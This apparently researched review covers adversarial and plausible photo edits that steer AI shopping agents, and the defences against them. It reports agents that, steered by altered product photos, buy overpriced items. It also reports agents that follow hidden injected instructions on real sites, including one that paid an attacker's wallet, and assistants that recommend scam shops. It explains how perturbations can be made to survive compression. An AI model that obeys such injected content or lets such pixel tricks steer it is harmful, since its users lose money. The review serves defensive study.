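Park and Kim found signs of this too. Images that contained readable text had 40% lower odds of persuading people, but text made no significant difference to the models' verdicts. Images that showed a person had 1.6 to 2.5 times the odds of a favourable verdict from the models, but showing a person made no significant difference to how people responded. A seller who adds a slogan or a smiling person to a photo may therefore gain more with agents than with shoppers. But these are correlations from a study of public-service messages, in which nobody was choosing a product.

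### How do researchers decide that a change is invisible?

A shopper can see that the lamp in an edited picture stands in a furnished room. Cherep and colleagues asked people which pictures they preferred and which ones matched, but not whether any looked edited. Whether people notice the edits matters more for perturbations, because an attacker depends on people not noticing them.

Most of the attack papers use a numerical measure to address whether people would notice the changes. Seip and Hein rely on their limit of 8/255 on how much each pixel can change. Qian and Kang use the same limit and add a similarity score called LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. PriceBlind's score was 0.033, where zero means no difference. LPIPS was designed to track human judgments of similarity, but it doesn't show whether a particular shopper would find a particular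 photo odd.

Kang and colleagues also used LPIPS, as one of the quantities they designed TRAP to keep low. They call TRAP's effects "human-imperceptible", although Seip and Hein thought the redrawn pictures often looked unnatural. A search that rewards a low LPIPS score may find pictures that score well but still look wrong to a person.

Jiang and colleagues used a model, GPT-4.1, as the judge. They told it that one of eight items on a page had been manipulated and asked which. It found the item 20% of the time when only the image had changed and 26% when the text had changed too, compared with 12.5% by guessing. It found cruder attacks, which put superlatives in the name or description, 97% to 98% of the time. These results are useful evidence about automatic screening, but a model may miss grain that a person would see in a plain white background, or detect a pattern that no person could.

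### What people noticed when researchers asked

A few studies of related attacks asked people whether they could spot altered images. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting (2026)*, participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as clean or perturbed. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At the lower budget, they also mislabelled more of the clean images. Some of their correct flags may therefore have been guesses, since someone who flags a quarter of all images at random will flag about a quarter of the altered ones.

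A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, all with a pixel budget of 16/255. Ten people looked at 40 images and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% from each of the two subtlest. The same budget can therefore produce changes that are much easier or harder to see, so knowing the budget isn't enough to conclude that a change is invisible. Because every image was altered, the test ranks the attacks but doesn't measure how many changes people would notice unprompted.

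The closest test to online shopping comes from *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which describes an attack on recommender systems that use product photos. In the test, 100 volunteers looked at 50 pairs of photos from two shopping datasets and tried to pick the original in each pair. They scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is fairly strong evidence that shoppers wouldn't notice the changes, because the volunteers knew one photo in each pair was altered and so had a much better chance of spotting it.

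Other tests mainly show that a new attack is harder to notice than an old one. *IAP* (2025), which alters a small patch of an image, showed pairs of images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an older attack. Participants could also answer that both images looked clean, so the low figure may include cases where they suspected an image but didn't pick it. Seeing obvious patches in the same session may also have made the subtle ones look clean.

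*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to WebMIRAGE, describes an attack on the part of a page that an advertiser controls. The attack uses an image generator to make natural-looking content, then changes pixels only in the darkest 30% of the area, where people are less likely to see the changes. Thirty participants compared screenshots of MIRAGE with screenshots of other attacks, and picked the other attack as the malicious one in 87% to 98% of cases. The other attacks were conspicuous, so this doesn't show that people would mistake a MIRAGE page for a clean one.

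*SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a more careful way to test whether people notice attacks that, like TRAP, have no limit on pixel changes. Each participant rates 106 images, some of them real, on how heavily modified they look, and the researchers exclude people who fail attention checks. A rating scale can record mild suspicion that a yes-or-no answer would miss.

None of these experiments tested whether shoppers would notice an altered thumbnail unprompted on an ordinary results page. Shoppers would probably notice less than participants who are looking for tampering. But a marketplace's staff, or a rival seller who suspects foul play, might enlarge the photo and examine it, so an image that passes at thumbnail size may still be risky for the seller who posted it.

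### Small changes can nudge people as well

People can respond to a change to an image without noticing it. Zhou and Firestone showed in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could often work out how a machine would label an image made to fool it. But many of the changes to those images were easy to see, so people could have made an educated guess.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested much smaller changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They made two altered versions of one photo, for example of an omelette. One alteration pushed neural networks towards "cat" and the other towards a different label. Participants looked at both versions for as long as they liked and chose the one that seemed more like a cat. The test is fair because the visible content of the photo doesn't favour either answer.

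With a budget of only 2/255, people gave the answer the perturbation was meant to produce in 52% of trials. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the images gave that answer in 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the budget. Every experiment of this kind had nearly 400 participants and found an effect in the same direction. Participants also gave different answers about the same pair of images when the question changed, so they were not just picking the less distorted one.

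On the utility scale used for the lamp photos, 52% corresponds to a gap of 0.08 and 85.3% to a gap of 1.76, about 22 times as large. A perturbation that makes a network classify an omelette as a cat gives people, at most, a slight bias toward "cat". When asked to classify single altered images, the people made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255.

A slight shift in people's choices could still matter across a large market. If 100,000 shoppers chose between two equally attractive lamps, a shift from 50% to 52% would bring one seller 2,000 extra sales. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak effect on individuals can be reliable across a population. But they tested resemblance to objects, and they say it is still unknown whether a perturbation can make someone look more trustworthy. It is just as uncertain whether one can make people want a lamp.

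### Is this advertising or a new kind of harm?

If the same photos sway people and agents, one could argue that this is ordinary advertising. Shops have long staged their goods, and an agent swayed by warm lighting may choose no worse than its user would have. On this view, existing rules against misleading photos, such as California's law on property listings, should cover photos edited to add a pool that doesn't exist.

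The human experiments support this view for plausible edits, at least in matters of taste. But matching the user's own weaknesses is a low standard. People may hand over their shopping partly because an agent can compare every price without getting tired, and few would want it to pay extra for a lamp because of the photo's lighting. Cherep and colleagues similarly warn that average agreement between people and agents can hide that both are easy to steer.

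Those who see a new harm point out that one edit can move many agents at once. An advertisement also reaches many people, and if a photo raises a lamp's share from 20% to 43% among both people and agents, it wins the same number of extra sales per thousand buyers. But a seller can find that photo more easily when the buyers are agents. Testing pictures on people takes time and money, and people's tastes vary. A seller can query the same model that customers' agents use as often as they like, and photos tuned on Gemini 3 Flash also worked on models from other companies.

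Users of agents also have less chance to learn. A shopper who buys a lamp because of a flattering photo can compare the lamp with the photo when it arrives and be warier next time. If an agent bought the lamp and the user never saw the photo, the user can't make that comparison, and the agent may begin its next task with no record that the user was disappointed. Users who describe exactly what they want will be better protected than others, because the photo has less room to influence the agent's choice. Cherep and colleagues raise this unequal protection as a question of fairness.

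For now, human customers limit how far sellers can visibly edit photos to attract agents. People usually see the same photos, so an edit that puts them off would lose sales. That limit will weaken if agents do more of the buying, and Cherep and colleagues suggest that online images could then drift towards the look agents prefer.

The comparison with advertising is much weaker for perturbations. People can see and judge an advertisement, even if it flatters the product. PRAC's pixel changes give shoppers no information about the item, and few people would notice them, so human customers do little to discourage their use. Showing users the winning photo before they pay would not help much with either kind of change, because they may like a plausible edit for the same reasons the agent did and would probably miss a perturbation.

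## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

None of the defences tested so far stops these attacks without a drawback, and the best choice depends on what the user asked for. When the user set a condition on price, checking the price separately before the click cut the success rate of the PriceBlind attack from 82% to 12%. This check doesn't help when any of several items would meet the request. The remaining options are to clean the photos or to make the model harder to fool. The most effective cleaning method kept an agent choosing correctly on most attacked pages, but it needs about four seconds of computing per page and works less well against an attacker who prepares for it.

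### Why common safeguards miss the attack

Companies such as Anthropic commonly protect agents with two filters, one for malicious text in what the agent reads and one for harmful actions. Seip and Hein point out that neither filter would detect PRAC, because the altered photo contains no words and buying a product is harmless.

Han and colleagues tested three existing safeguards against WebMIRAGE, which succeeded in 91.9% of cases without them. WebSentinel, which searches the page's text for injected instructions, reduced the success rate to 86.5%. Consistency Check, which writes its own captions for the images and compares them with the agent's interpretation, reduced it only to 90.5%, probably because the captioning model still describes an altered photo of a lamp as a lamp. WebGuard, which rates the risk of each action before the browser carries it out, did not change the success rate.

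Consistency Check also harmed performance on ordinary tasks more than it weakened the attack. It cut clean accuracy, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly without an attack, from 100% to 92.5%. The baseline was 100% because the test included only tasks the agent had already completed on the clean page.

### Compressing, blurring and adding noise

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so a defender can try to change those values before the model sees the photo. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, blurring averages neighbouring pixels, and adding random noise masks the perturbation.

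The table compares these treatments in two studies. The PRAC figures are averages over four models, tested with the prompt used to prepare the attack. The clean baseline for that prompt was about 21%. The two studies used different kinds of noise of roughly similar strength.

| Treatment | PRAC, selection rate | WebMIRAGE, attack success | WebMIRAGE, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
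| JPEG, quality 75 | 22.6% | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Weaker noise | 38.9% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Stronger noise | 23.0% | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Compression almost eliminated PRAC's effect, but WebMIRAGE still worked in three out of four cases. WebMIRAGE's perturbation budget was twice as large as PRAC's, which probably explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Qian and Kang report that PriceBlind, with the same budget as PRAC, still succeeded in 72% of scenarios after harsher compression. They randomly resized and padded the screenshot while preparing the attack, which may have helped the pattern survive other changes, such as compression.

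The type of change matters as well as its size. Darkening the picture by 15 steps, almost twice PRAC's budget, reduced the selection rate by less than three points. Darkening shifts nearly all the pixels equally, so the pattern stays intact.

Attackers can also prepare for compression. For example, if the compressor rounds values to the nearest 10, a perturbation that raises a value from 52 to 54 disappears, because both numbers become 50. An attacker who knows about the rounding can raise the value to 56 instead, which becomes 60, so the change survives and grows.

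When Seip and Hein included JPEG compression in preparing their photos, PRAC's average selection rate after compression rose from 22.6% to 41.3%, and its rate with Qwen3-VL rose from 21.6% to 53.3%. Compression still removed more than half of the attack's gain on average, so it is worth having, and a marketplace that recompresses its sellers' photos already has this protection. But a defender who tests compression only against attacks prepared without it will overestimate how well it protects.

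### Redrawing the photo with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to bury much of the perturbation, then reconstructs the picture with an image generator trained to remove noise. The reconstruction should contain the lamp but not the attacker's pattern. Seip and Hein noted that the method was untested on screenshots and expected it to be too slow for an agent that looks at a new screen at every step.

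*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested it in November. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL, had to find a named kind of product among five cards on a mock shop page. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product with a budget of 64/255, eight times PRAC's. People could see such changes but still recognised the products. The attacker also designed some of the alterations to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur. Without a defence, the strongest type of attack got the agent to click the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

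The table gives the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose the right product. The researchers adjusted the first three defences to reduce performance on clean pages by about the same amount, so that none would look better merely because it changed the picture more.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
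| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Purification | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Stronger purification | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Purification did far better than the simpler treatments in both situations. Against a prepared attacker, the agent chose correctly less often with JPEG or noise than it would have by guessing at random (20%). The stronger form of purification looks like the better choice, since it lowers accuracy on clean pages by only about two more points and loses much less to a prepared attacker. However, attackers find it hard to calculate gradients through a random, multi-step reconstruction, so a better attack might do more damage. Lin and colleagues treat the last column as an upper limit for the purifiers.

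This purifier has become much faster, but it still adds a delay. The original version took 46 seconds to reconstruct a shop page once, while the faster version took about one second on a data-centre graphics processor and protected the agent about as well. But the agent combined its answers from four reconstructions of each page, which take roughly four seconds unless they run in parallel. At that rate, a shopping task with 20 screens would need about 84 seconds. For photographs containing text, the best results used 20 reconstructions, or about 28 seconds per image.

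Image size matters even more than speed. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink a picture to 256 pixels square because their image generator works at that size. The shrinking cut accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, because small letters disappear. Lin and colleagues avoided most of this loss by dividing the full-size picture into overlapping tiles and cleaning each one.

Cleaning only the suspicious parts of a page does little to preserve accuracy, because the attacker alters the product photos, which the agent also needs to see. Cleaning only the photos lowered accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole page. An automatic estimate of how much cleaning each picture needed also failed, because it barely rose when the photo was under attack. With this estimate, the agent chose correctly on 56.7% of attacked pages, compared with 75.0% for a fixed setting that lowered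 accuracy on clean pages by the same amount.

Each of these tests had one right answer. They show that purification can stop an agent from picking the wrong kind of product, but they don't measure whether it stops PRAC from swaying a choice among five suitable ones.

### Shifting the pixels

Moving the picture relative to the model's grid of patches takes much less computation. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) found that moving an altered picture by three pixels could restore the model's correct answer. Moving it by 14 pixels, the width of that model's patches, had much less effect. The 14-pixel shift keeps the altered pixels together in the same arrangement within each patch, whereas the three-pixel shift regroups them.

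SmoothShift smooths the picture lightly, then shifts, rotates or rescales it by a random amount. It needs no retraining or extra model calls. On questions about text in photographs, an attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 71.1% to 4.4%. SmoothShift raised it back to 56.2%, but lowered accuracy by 4.2 points when there was no attack.

Attackers regained part of their images' effect by optimising them against many random versions of the defence, although the model still did better than with no defence. *SmoothShift* covers image descriptions, questions and classification, but not shopping agents. The defence may be less effective against PRAC and WebMIRAGE because their designers already trained the photos to work in several positions.

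A related method, randomised smoothing, combines a model's outputs for several noisy copies of an image. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), it appeared to protect models' confidence scores from an attack designed without smoothing in mind, but failed once the attacker took smoothing into account. Every image-cleaning method that researchers have tested against an attacker who planned for it has the same weakness, though purification lost the least protection.

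### Retraining the model to resist

Developers can instead train the model on altered images. Robust-CLIP retrains the image encoder so that small pixel changes move its embeddings less. AdPO uses preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour good answers over bad ones. Qian and Kang found that Robust-CLIP cut the PriceBlind attack's success rate from 82% to 58%, and AdPO cut it to 53%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96% to 93% with Robust-CLIP and to 95% with AdPO.

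Both rates are close to the 50% that random clicking would produce, so retraining may have removed most of the steering without correcting the models' errors about the price. The user would still overpay in more than half of the attacked purchases.

The small losses of accuracy on unaltered images may also understate the harm to agents that read a lot of small print. Chen and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, scored 48.6% on questions about text in photographs without defensive training, 35.5% with AdPO and 25.3% with another defensive training method. Such training could do more harm than good for an agent that reads prices and sizes from screenshots.

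### Evening out the presentation

Methods that remove perturbations, such as compression, don't undo plausible edits like changing a scene from daylight to evening. Cherep and colleagues instead tried what they call image normalisation. Before a VLM compares two photos, an image-editing model evens out features that should not affect the decision. For example, it might give two lamps the same kind of background and light.

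One round of normalisation reduced the advantage of optimised photos, and three rounds reduced it further. The researchers tried several rounds because the optimised photos had gone through many rounds of editing. After three rounds, the VLMs still somewhat favoured the optimised photos.

The VLMs also changed their answers more often when the order of the photos changed. Cherep and colleagues take this as further evidence that normalisation had weakened the preference for the edited photo. But if two lamps look equally good to a shopping agent, position can decide its choice, so normalisation may shift the advantage from the seller with the best photo to the one with the best place on the page.

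Normalisation also involves a lot of image generation. If every round redraws every photo, three rounds for a page of eight lamps require 24 new images before the agent chooses.

The editing model must also separate relevant details from irrelevant ones, which is hard for features such as a swimming pool. Removing a real pool hides something the buyer would pay for, while keeping an invented one lets the deception succeed. The model would need the listing's facts as well as its photos to tell whether the pool is real.

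### Asking the model to reconsider

Adding instructions to the model's prompt costs almost nothing. Seip and Hein tested two such defences against PRAC. An instruction hierarchy tells the model to give its developer's and user's instructions priority over anything written in images or on web pages. A reflection prompt shows the model its first choice and asks whether that is the best product visible.

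| Model | No defence | Instruction hierarchy | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 93.3% | 91.9% | 66.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.5% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 97.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| EvoCUA | 75.4% | 67.9% | 62.3% |

The hierarchy had little effect, as one would expect when the photo contains no instructions that it could give lower priority. Reflection helped Qwen3-VL considerably and EvoCUA somewhat, but even the lowest rate in the table is about three times the clean baseline. The model still sees the altered photo when it reconsiders, so the photo can influence the second answer too.

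The wording of a reflection prompt also needs care. Seip and Hein warn that a question such as "Are you sure this is the best choice?" could make the model assume it was wrong and switch for no good reason. Such a prompt would make the attack succeed less often, but partly by making the agent abandon good choices.

### Replacing the labels

WebMIRAGE works by making the model write the label of the attacker's item. Han and colleagues replaced simple labels, such as A, with random six-character codes that changed at every step. The attacker can't know the code in advance, and there are too many possible codes to train for them all. On retail tasks, the attack's average success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%.

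Clean accuracy fell almost as far, from 100% to 15.9%. With MiniCPM-o, the agent completed only 5.3% of ordinary tasks and the attack succeeded in 5.5% of cases. Much of the apparent protection may come from the agent failing at the task, since an agent that can rarely produce a valid label will also rarely click the attacker's item.

Han and colleagues suggest that training could teach models to use random labels, but they leave open whether the protection would last. The models tested were old. Current ones would probably copy a six-character code far more reliably, but they might then select the altered photo by its new label just as reliably. The defence also can't protect agents that click by screen coordinates.

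### Checking the price before the click

Qian and Kang got their best results with a design they call Verify-then-Act, in which separate software checks critical conditions before the agent may carry out its choice. The check can use fixed rules, such as comparing two numbers, so a persuasive photo cannot influence it.

With this check, PriceBlind's success rate fell from 82% to 12%. Adding the hardened Robust-CLIP encoder lowered it only slightly further, to 9%. Clean accuracy fell from 96% to 88% with the check alone and to 87% with both.

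Whether the check is worth using depends on how common attacks are. It raises the agent's failure rate on clean pages from 4% to 12%, but cuts how often the agent buys the expensive item on attacked pages from 82% to 12%. If all failures are equally bad for the user, the check does more good than harm once about one purchase in ten involves an altered photo. A blocked purchase is usually less harmful than a wrong one, so the real threshold may be lower.

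The check is only as reliable as the information it uses. If it reads the price from the screenshot with text-recognition software, an attacker can try to fool that software instead, as Qian and Kang acknowledge. Reading the price from the page's code or the cart avoids this problem, and a seller can't easily falsify that number because the shop controls it and will charge it.

A shop can usually confirm a lamp's price, rating and delivery date from its own records. Colour and material are harder to verify because they often come from a description the seller wrote, and checking that description against the photo means relying on the image again, which the check was meant to avoid.

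### When every item is acceptable

A check of this kind passes or fails each item. If five lamps meet the user's conditions, all five pass, and an altered photo can still steer the agent towards any of them. Every product in the mock shop was a valid choice, so a price check would have approved every purchase that PRAC caused there. Verify-then-Act's success against PriceBlind therefore doesn't show how well it would work against PRAC.

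Users can reduce the risk by stating their preferences as specific conditions. A request for the cheapest white ceramic lamp with at least 4.5 stars usually has one right answer, which software can check. A request for something "budget-friendly" is harder to check because it contains no number to compare. It also left Qian and Kang's agent more vulnerable to PriceBlind, which succeeded about 91% of the time with that wording and 68% of the time with a strict price limit.

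But people often want an agent to choose because they don't know their exact criteria, and some of what they want is visual. A developer could let the agent use photos to decide which lamps are white, then rank those lamps only by price, rating and delivery time. Warm light in a photo would then not directly affect the ranking, although a perturbation might still get a black lamp onto the list. The agent would no longer judge which lamp looks best, which may be the reason for using photos. None of these studies tests such a design.

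### What can the user catch?

OpenAI's and Google's browsing agents can let the user make the final decision on a payment. None of the attack studies tested this step with users, so they don't show how often people would reject a steered purchase.

Whether asking users to confirm a purchase protects them probably depends on what the confirmation displays. A user who set a limit of $50 can see that a $499 coffee machine breaks it. A user who asked for the cheapest machine also needs to know the price of the others, so a message that lists only the chosen item and its price isn't enough. Listing the cheapest qualifying alternative would help, and when several items are acceptable, it would also show how much more the user would pay for the agent's choice.

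Cherep and colleagues found that three rounds of normalisation also reduced people's preference for optimised photos, so a confirmation page with normalised photos might help the user as well as the model.

Frequent confirmations take up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Qian and Kang recommend asking for human review when the picture and the text conflict, which would interrupt fewer purchases. That rule suits an expensive item presented as a bargain, but it wouldn't apply when an agent chooses among five suitable lamps, because their pictures and text don't conflict. They also advise companies to record agents' decisions for later analysis. These records could reveal a seller whose products are chosen unusually often, but only after customers have bought them.

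## Can these weaknesses be found before they are exploited in live use?

Many of these weaknesses can be found before they are exploited. Anyone with paid access to a model can use a few hundred requests to measure how much an ordinary photo edit shifts its choices. But an audit covers only the changes the auditor thinks to try. The safety tests that Anthropic and OpenAI highlight mostly measure whether a model obeys malicious instructions or harmful requests. Criminals have already used hidden text on real websites to target agents. The live cases reported so far involve text and fake shops, and a purchase steered by a photo would be much harder to spot.

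### How competition could find a weakness

Cherep and colleagues expect that either attackers or sellers will discover agents' visual preferences. Attackers may search for them, or sellers may find them by accident as they keep the photos that sell best and copy those of successful rivals.

Suppose agents make 30% of the visits to a page of five lamps, and people make the rest. A new photo of one lamp raises its selection rate among agents from 20% to 30% but doesn't change people's choices. The lamp's overall selection rate rises from 20% to 23%, so the seller keeps the photo, and rivals may copy its style.

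Competing sellers will find these preferences slowly this way while agents are few, and faster as agents do more of the shopping. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 23%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the seller would need about 2,940 visits with each photo. If agents made 60% of the visits, the seller would need about 770 with each photo, and if agents made all of them, about 290.

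An attacker searching deliberately for weaknesses doesn't have to wait for sales, because they can show the photos to the model directly. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed audit procedure would also work for manipulation. They plan to release their code and data.

Sellers are also getting advice about photos for AI systems. Advanced Web Ranking's *Images in AI Search*, a guide for online shops, recommends photos of products in furnished settings over plain catalogue shots, as long as each object is clear. The guide's reasoning is that Google's AI search can look up several objects in one picture, so a room scene gives a shop more ways to appear in the results. Photoroom, which sells photo-editing software, urges sellers to prepare their product data and pictures for agents. At least one plugin for online shops scores product photos for AI shoppers and can place a product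 in a generated scene, at a cent per edit after a free allowance.

The search in *Visual Persuasion* also arrived at furnished settings, among other changes. A seller who follows this advice just to be found may still end up with photos that sway agents. The seller also can't easily tell whether the new photo worked because, according to Advanced Web Ranking, nobody can currently measure whether a particular image change caused an AI system to cite a product.

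Photos may matter less in live shopping than this advice suggests. *Welcome to the B2A Economy* (Moore and Moore, 2026) tested four consumer agents (Grok Bot, Muse, Instinct and Dots) in 11,307 completed runs and found that they chose mainly on price and reviews. Moore and Moore work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and ran the tests with a company that has commercial customers, but their result fits the finding that a low rating undid most of a false badge's effect. Photos could still decide between products with similar prices and reviews.

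### Why a steered purchase leaves little trace

A steered purchase can meet every condition in the request, so the buyer has no reason to complain. The order confirmation doesn't list the other lamps on the page, and it can't show which one the agent would have chosen with a different photo. By the time anyone investigates, the seller may have replaced the photo.

A single odd choice doesn't prove much either, because agents' ordinary choices vary. In *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* (Manic, 2026), three Claude models made 1,980 picks from the same 20 products and never agreed on the top one. Moore and Moore found more agreement. A product picked by one of their four agents had a 73% chance of being picked by at least one of the others, but all four chose the same top product in fewer than a quarter of cases. An investigator who checked one agent's choice by asking a second agent would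 therefore often get a different answer even without manipulation.

People also fail to notice when an agent serves them badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel test, which participants didn't know about at first, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted for some people and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 for others. People with the weaker agent got worse deals, and The Decoder reported that they didn't notice. No one altered any photos in this experiment, but a buyer whose agent was steered towards a particular lamp is in much the same position, since they don't see the deal they missed.

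Better records would help investigators test whether a photo steered the agent's choice. If the agent's software saved the screenshot, the list of candidates and the name of the model that made the choice, they could rerun the decision many times with the suspect photo and with a plain one. If the agent chose the lamp in 70% of runs with the seller's photo and 25% with the plain one, the photo would be the likely cause. Saving every screen would take up storage and could expose private information, so a company might keep only the page on which the agent made its choice.

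### What attackers have done on real websites

The clearest evidence from live use involves hidden text. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported two campaigns that the security company Zscaler had found by July. In both, the attackers raised their sites in search results so agents would be more likely to find them, then put instructions where people would not look, such as off the edge of the screen or in data meant for machines.

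One site imitated the documentation for programming software. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then gave them steps for sending the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 language models, and the agent made the payment with four of them.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text instructing agents to treat it as the authoritative version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly judged it legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave the models the genuine site, the imitation fooled none of them. A shopping agent could similarly check facts by comparing a listing with the manufacturer's page, but that wouldn't establish which of two genuine lamps it should prefer.

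Zscaler found real attack sites, but it measured failure rates in its own tests, so those rates don't show how many agents in ordinary use paid the attackers.

AI assistants also lead people to dishonest shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as copies of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and only 9% warned against it. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) likewise reports that assistants were sending shoppers to sites scammers had built with AI.

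In November, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) described a test in which nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. These totals don't separate the influence of pictures from that of prices or text, so they are evidence that current agents fall for false offers, but not that altered photos work.

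Other sellers use AI to mislead human customers. Good Morning America reported on a man who ordered caps after seeing a polished advertisement about a craftsman closing his workshop, then learned that they were coming from mainland China. Agents may read similar listings, but the sellers designed them for people.

None of these reports describes a seller who altered a photo to sway an agent, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Investigators can find hidden instructions by searching a page's code for suspicious sentences, whereas a photo of a lamp in warmer light looks like ordinary advertising.

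### How to audit an agent's taste in photos

An audit can start with two listings for the same lamp that share a title, price, rating and description but have different photos. One shows the original photo and the other shows the lamp in, for example, warmer light. The auditor should first pass both photos through the same editing software, as in *Visual Persuasion*. If the agent would treat the duplicate as suspicious, the auditor can use two similar lamps and edit each photo in turn.

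The agent then chooses one photo, and the auditor repeats the test with the order reversed. If the agent's choice changes with the order, the auditor counts half a win for each photo, because discarding the pair would inflate the result.

If the light makes no difference, the edited photo should win half the time. The number of comparisons depends on how small a shift the auditor wants to detect. For a shift from 50% to 60%, it is

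n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true rate is 60%, four audits out of five will detect the shift. Showing each pair in both orders brings the total to 388 requests. Detecting a shift to 70% would take 47 comparisons, while detecting a shift to 55% would take 783.

The 194 comparisons have to be independent, and repeated questions about one lamp are not. An auditor who asked 194 times about a single lamp would learn a lot about that lamp but little about lamps in general. If the auditor instead asks ten times about each of many lamps, and answers about the same lamp have a correlation of 0.3, the total needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 718 answers spread over 72 lamps. Using more lamps and asking fewer questions about each reduces that total.

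The automated search in *Visual Persuasion* can suggest which edits to test. If the auditor tests many, a few may seem to work by chance, so each apparent success needs a second test on new lamps.

Researchers have already run audits of this kind with text. In experiments reported by MIT Media Lab, agents chose between products identical except for a short persuasive message, and the messages consistently shifted their choices. Changes in order, price, rating and wording shifted agents' choices far more than people's. Cherep and colleagues call such tests behavioural, to distinguish them from tests of whether a model can complete a task, and cite Anthropic's Bloom toolkit as a recent example.

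Cherep and colleagues suggest using audit measurements to define more clearly when image-based agents should not be used at all. For example, a company might accept a five-point shift in an agent's choices between lamps but not between job applicants.

### What an audit misses

The design above tests only the edit the auditor chose. A model that ignores warm light may still respond to a garden or a smiling person, and testing ordinary edits doesn't show whether the model is vulnerable to perturbations. Outsiders can't easily test commercial models for that, because the strongest attacks require access to the model's internals. Developers have that access, so they could run an attack such as PRAC on their own model to find out how vulnerable it would be to someone who had stolen or closely copied it.

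The user's request can also change the result. When Moore and Moore asked agents to choose between two hair stylers, the agents chose the cheaper Shark 91% of the time. When the user said they needed something for daily use, the agents chose the more expensive Dyson 88% of the time. An audit that used only a general request could miss a photo edit that matters for a specific one, such as an edit that makes a lamp look better suited to reading.

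An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a wooden background raises the selection rate of half the lamps by 15 percentage points and lowers the rate of the others by 15, the average shift is zero, but the background still changes many purchases. The auditor can look for this by checking whether the shift differs between lamps, which requires more than one or two comparisons per lamp.

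Results for one model may not hold for another, even from the same company. The three Claude models never agreed on a top product, so auditing one may not show how the others behave. A company would have to repeat the audit with each new version, and with any other model that handles part of its system's work.

The finished product also contains more than the model. According to Moore and Moore, agents first check what they have stored about the user's preferences. Muse then almost always searches Meta's own catalogue and retrieves up to 50 options, and when it also browses the web, it looks at an average of only three product pages. A photo can't affect the choice if the agent never sees its listing. Of the agents they tested, only Muse fully shows users how it did its research, so an outside auditor of the others would see the final choice but not which photos the agent had looked at.

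An audit shows what could sway an agent, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. To detect exploitation, a marketplace could compare how agents and people respond when a seller changes a photo. If a lamp's selection rate doubles among agents but stays the same among people, the marketplace would have reason to inspect the photo. This comparison would work well for perturbations, which barely affect people, but less well for plausible edits, which people like too. The marketplace would also need to recognise which visitors are agents, and an agent working in the user's own browser may look like the user.

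### What do developers test?

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results on prompt injection. Its summaries of agent safety tests for Claude Opus 5, in July, and Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, both list malicious use of agents that write code or operate computers, influence campaigns that run without human help, and resistance to prompt injection. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the November system card, also has sections on influence campaigns and prompt injection.

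The table of contents of another Anthropic card lists tests of injection through code, computer use and browsing, and Anthropic also offers outsiders rewards for attacking the models. A separate heading covers tests for political bias, social bias in answers to questions, and reliability on elections. These come closest to measuring a preference, but no heading refers to how an agent chooses between products when their presentation changes.

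OpenAI's published tests have a similar emphasis. VentureBeat reported that the system card for GPT-5.2 gave results on prompt injection but did not separate them by where the attack appeared. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked directly through the chat but worked more often through tools and outside content. A seller's photo reaches the agent as outside content.

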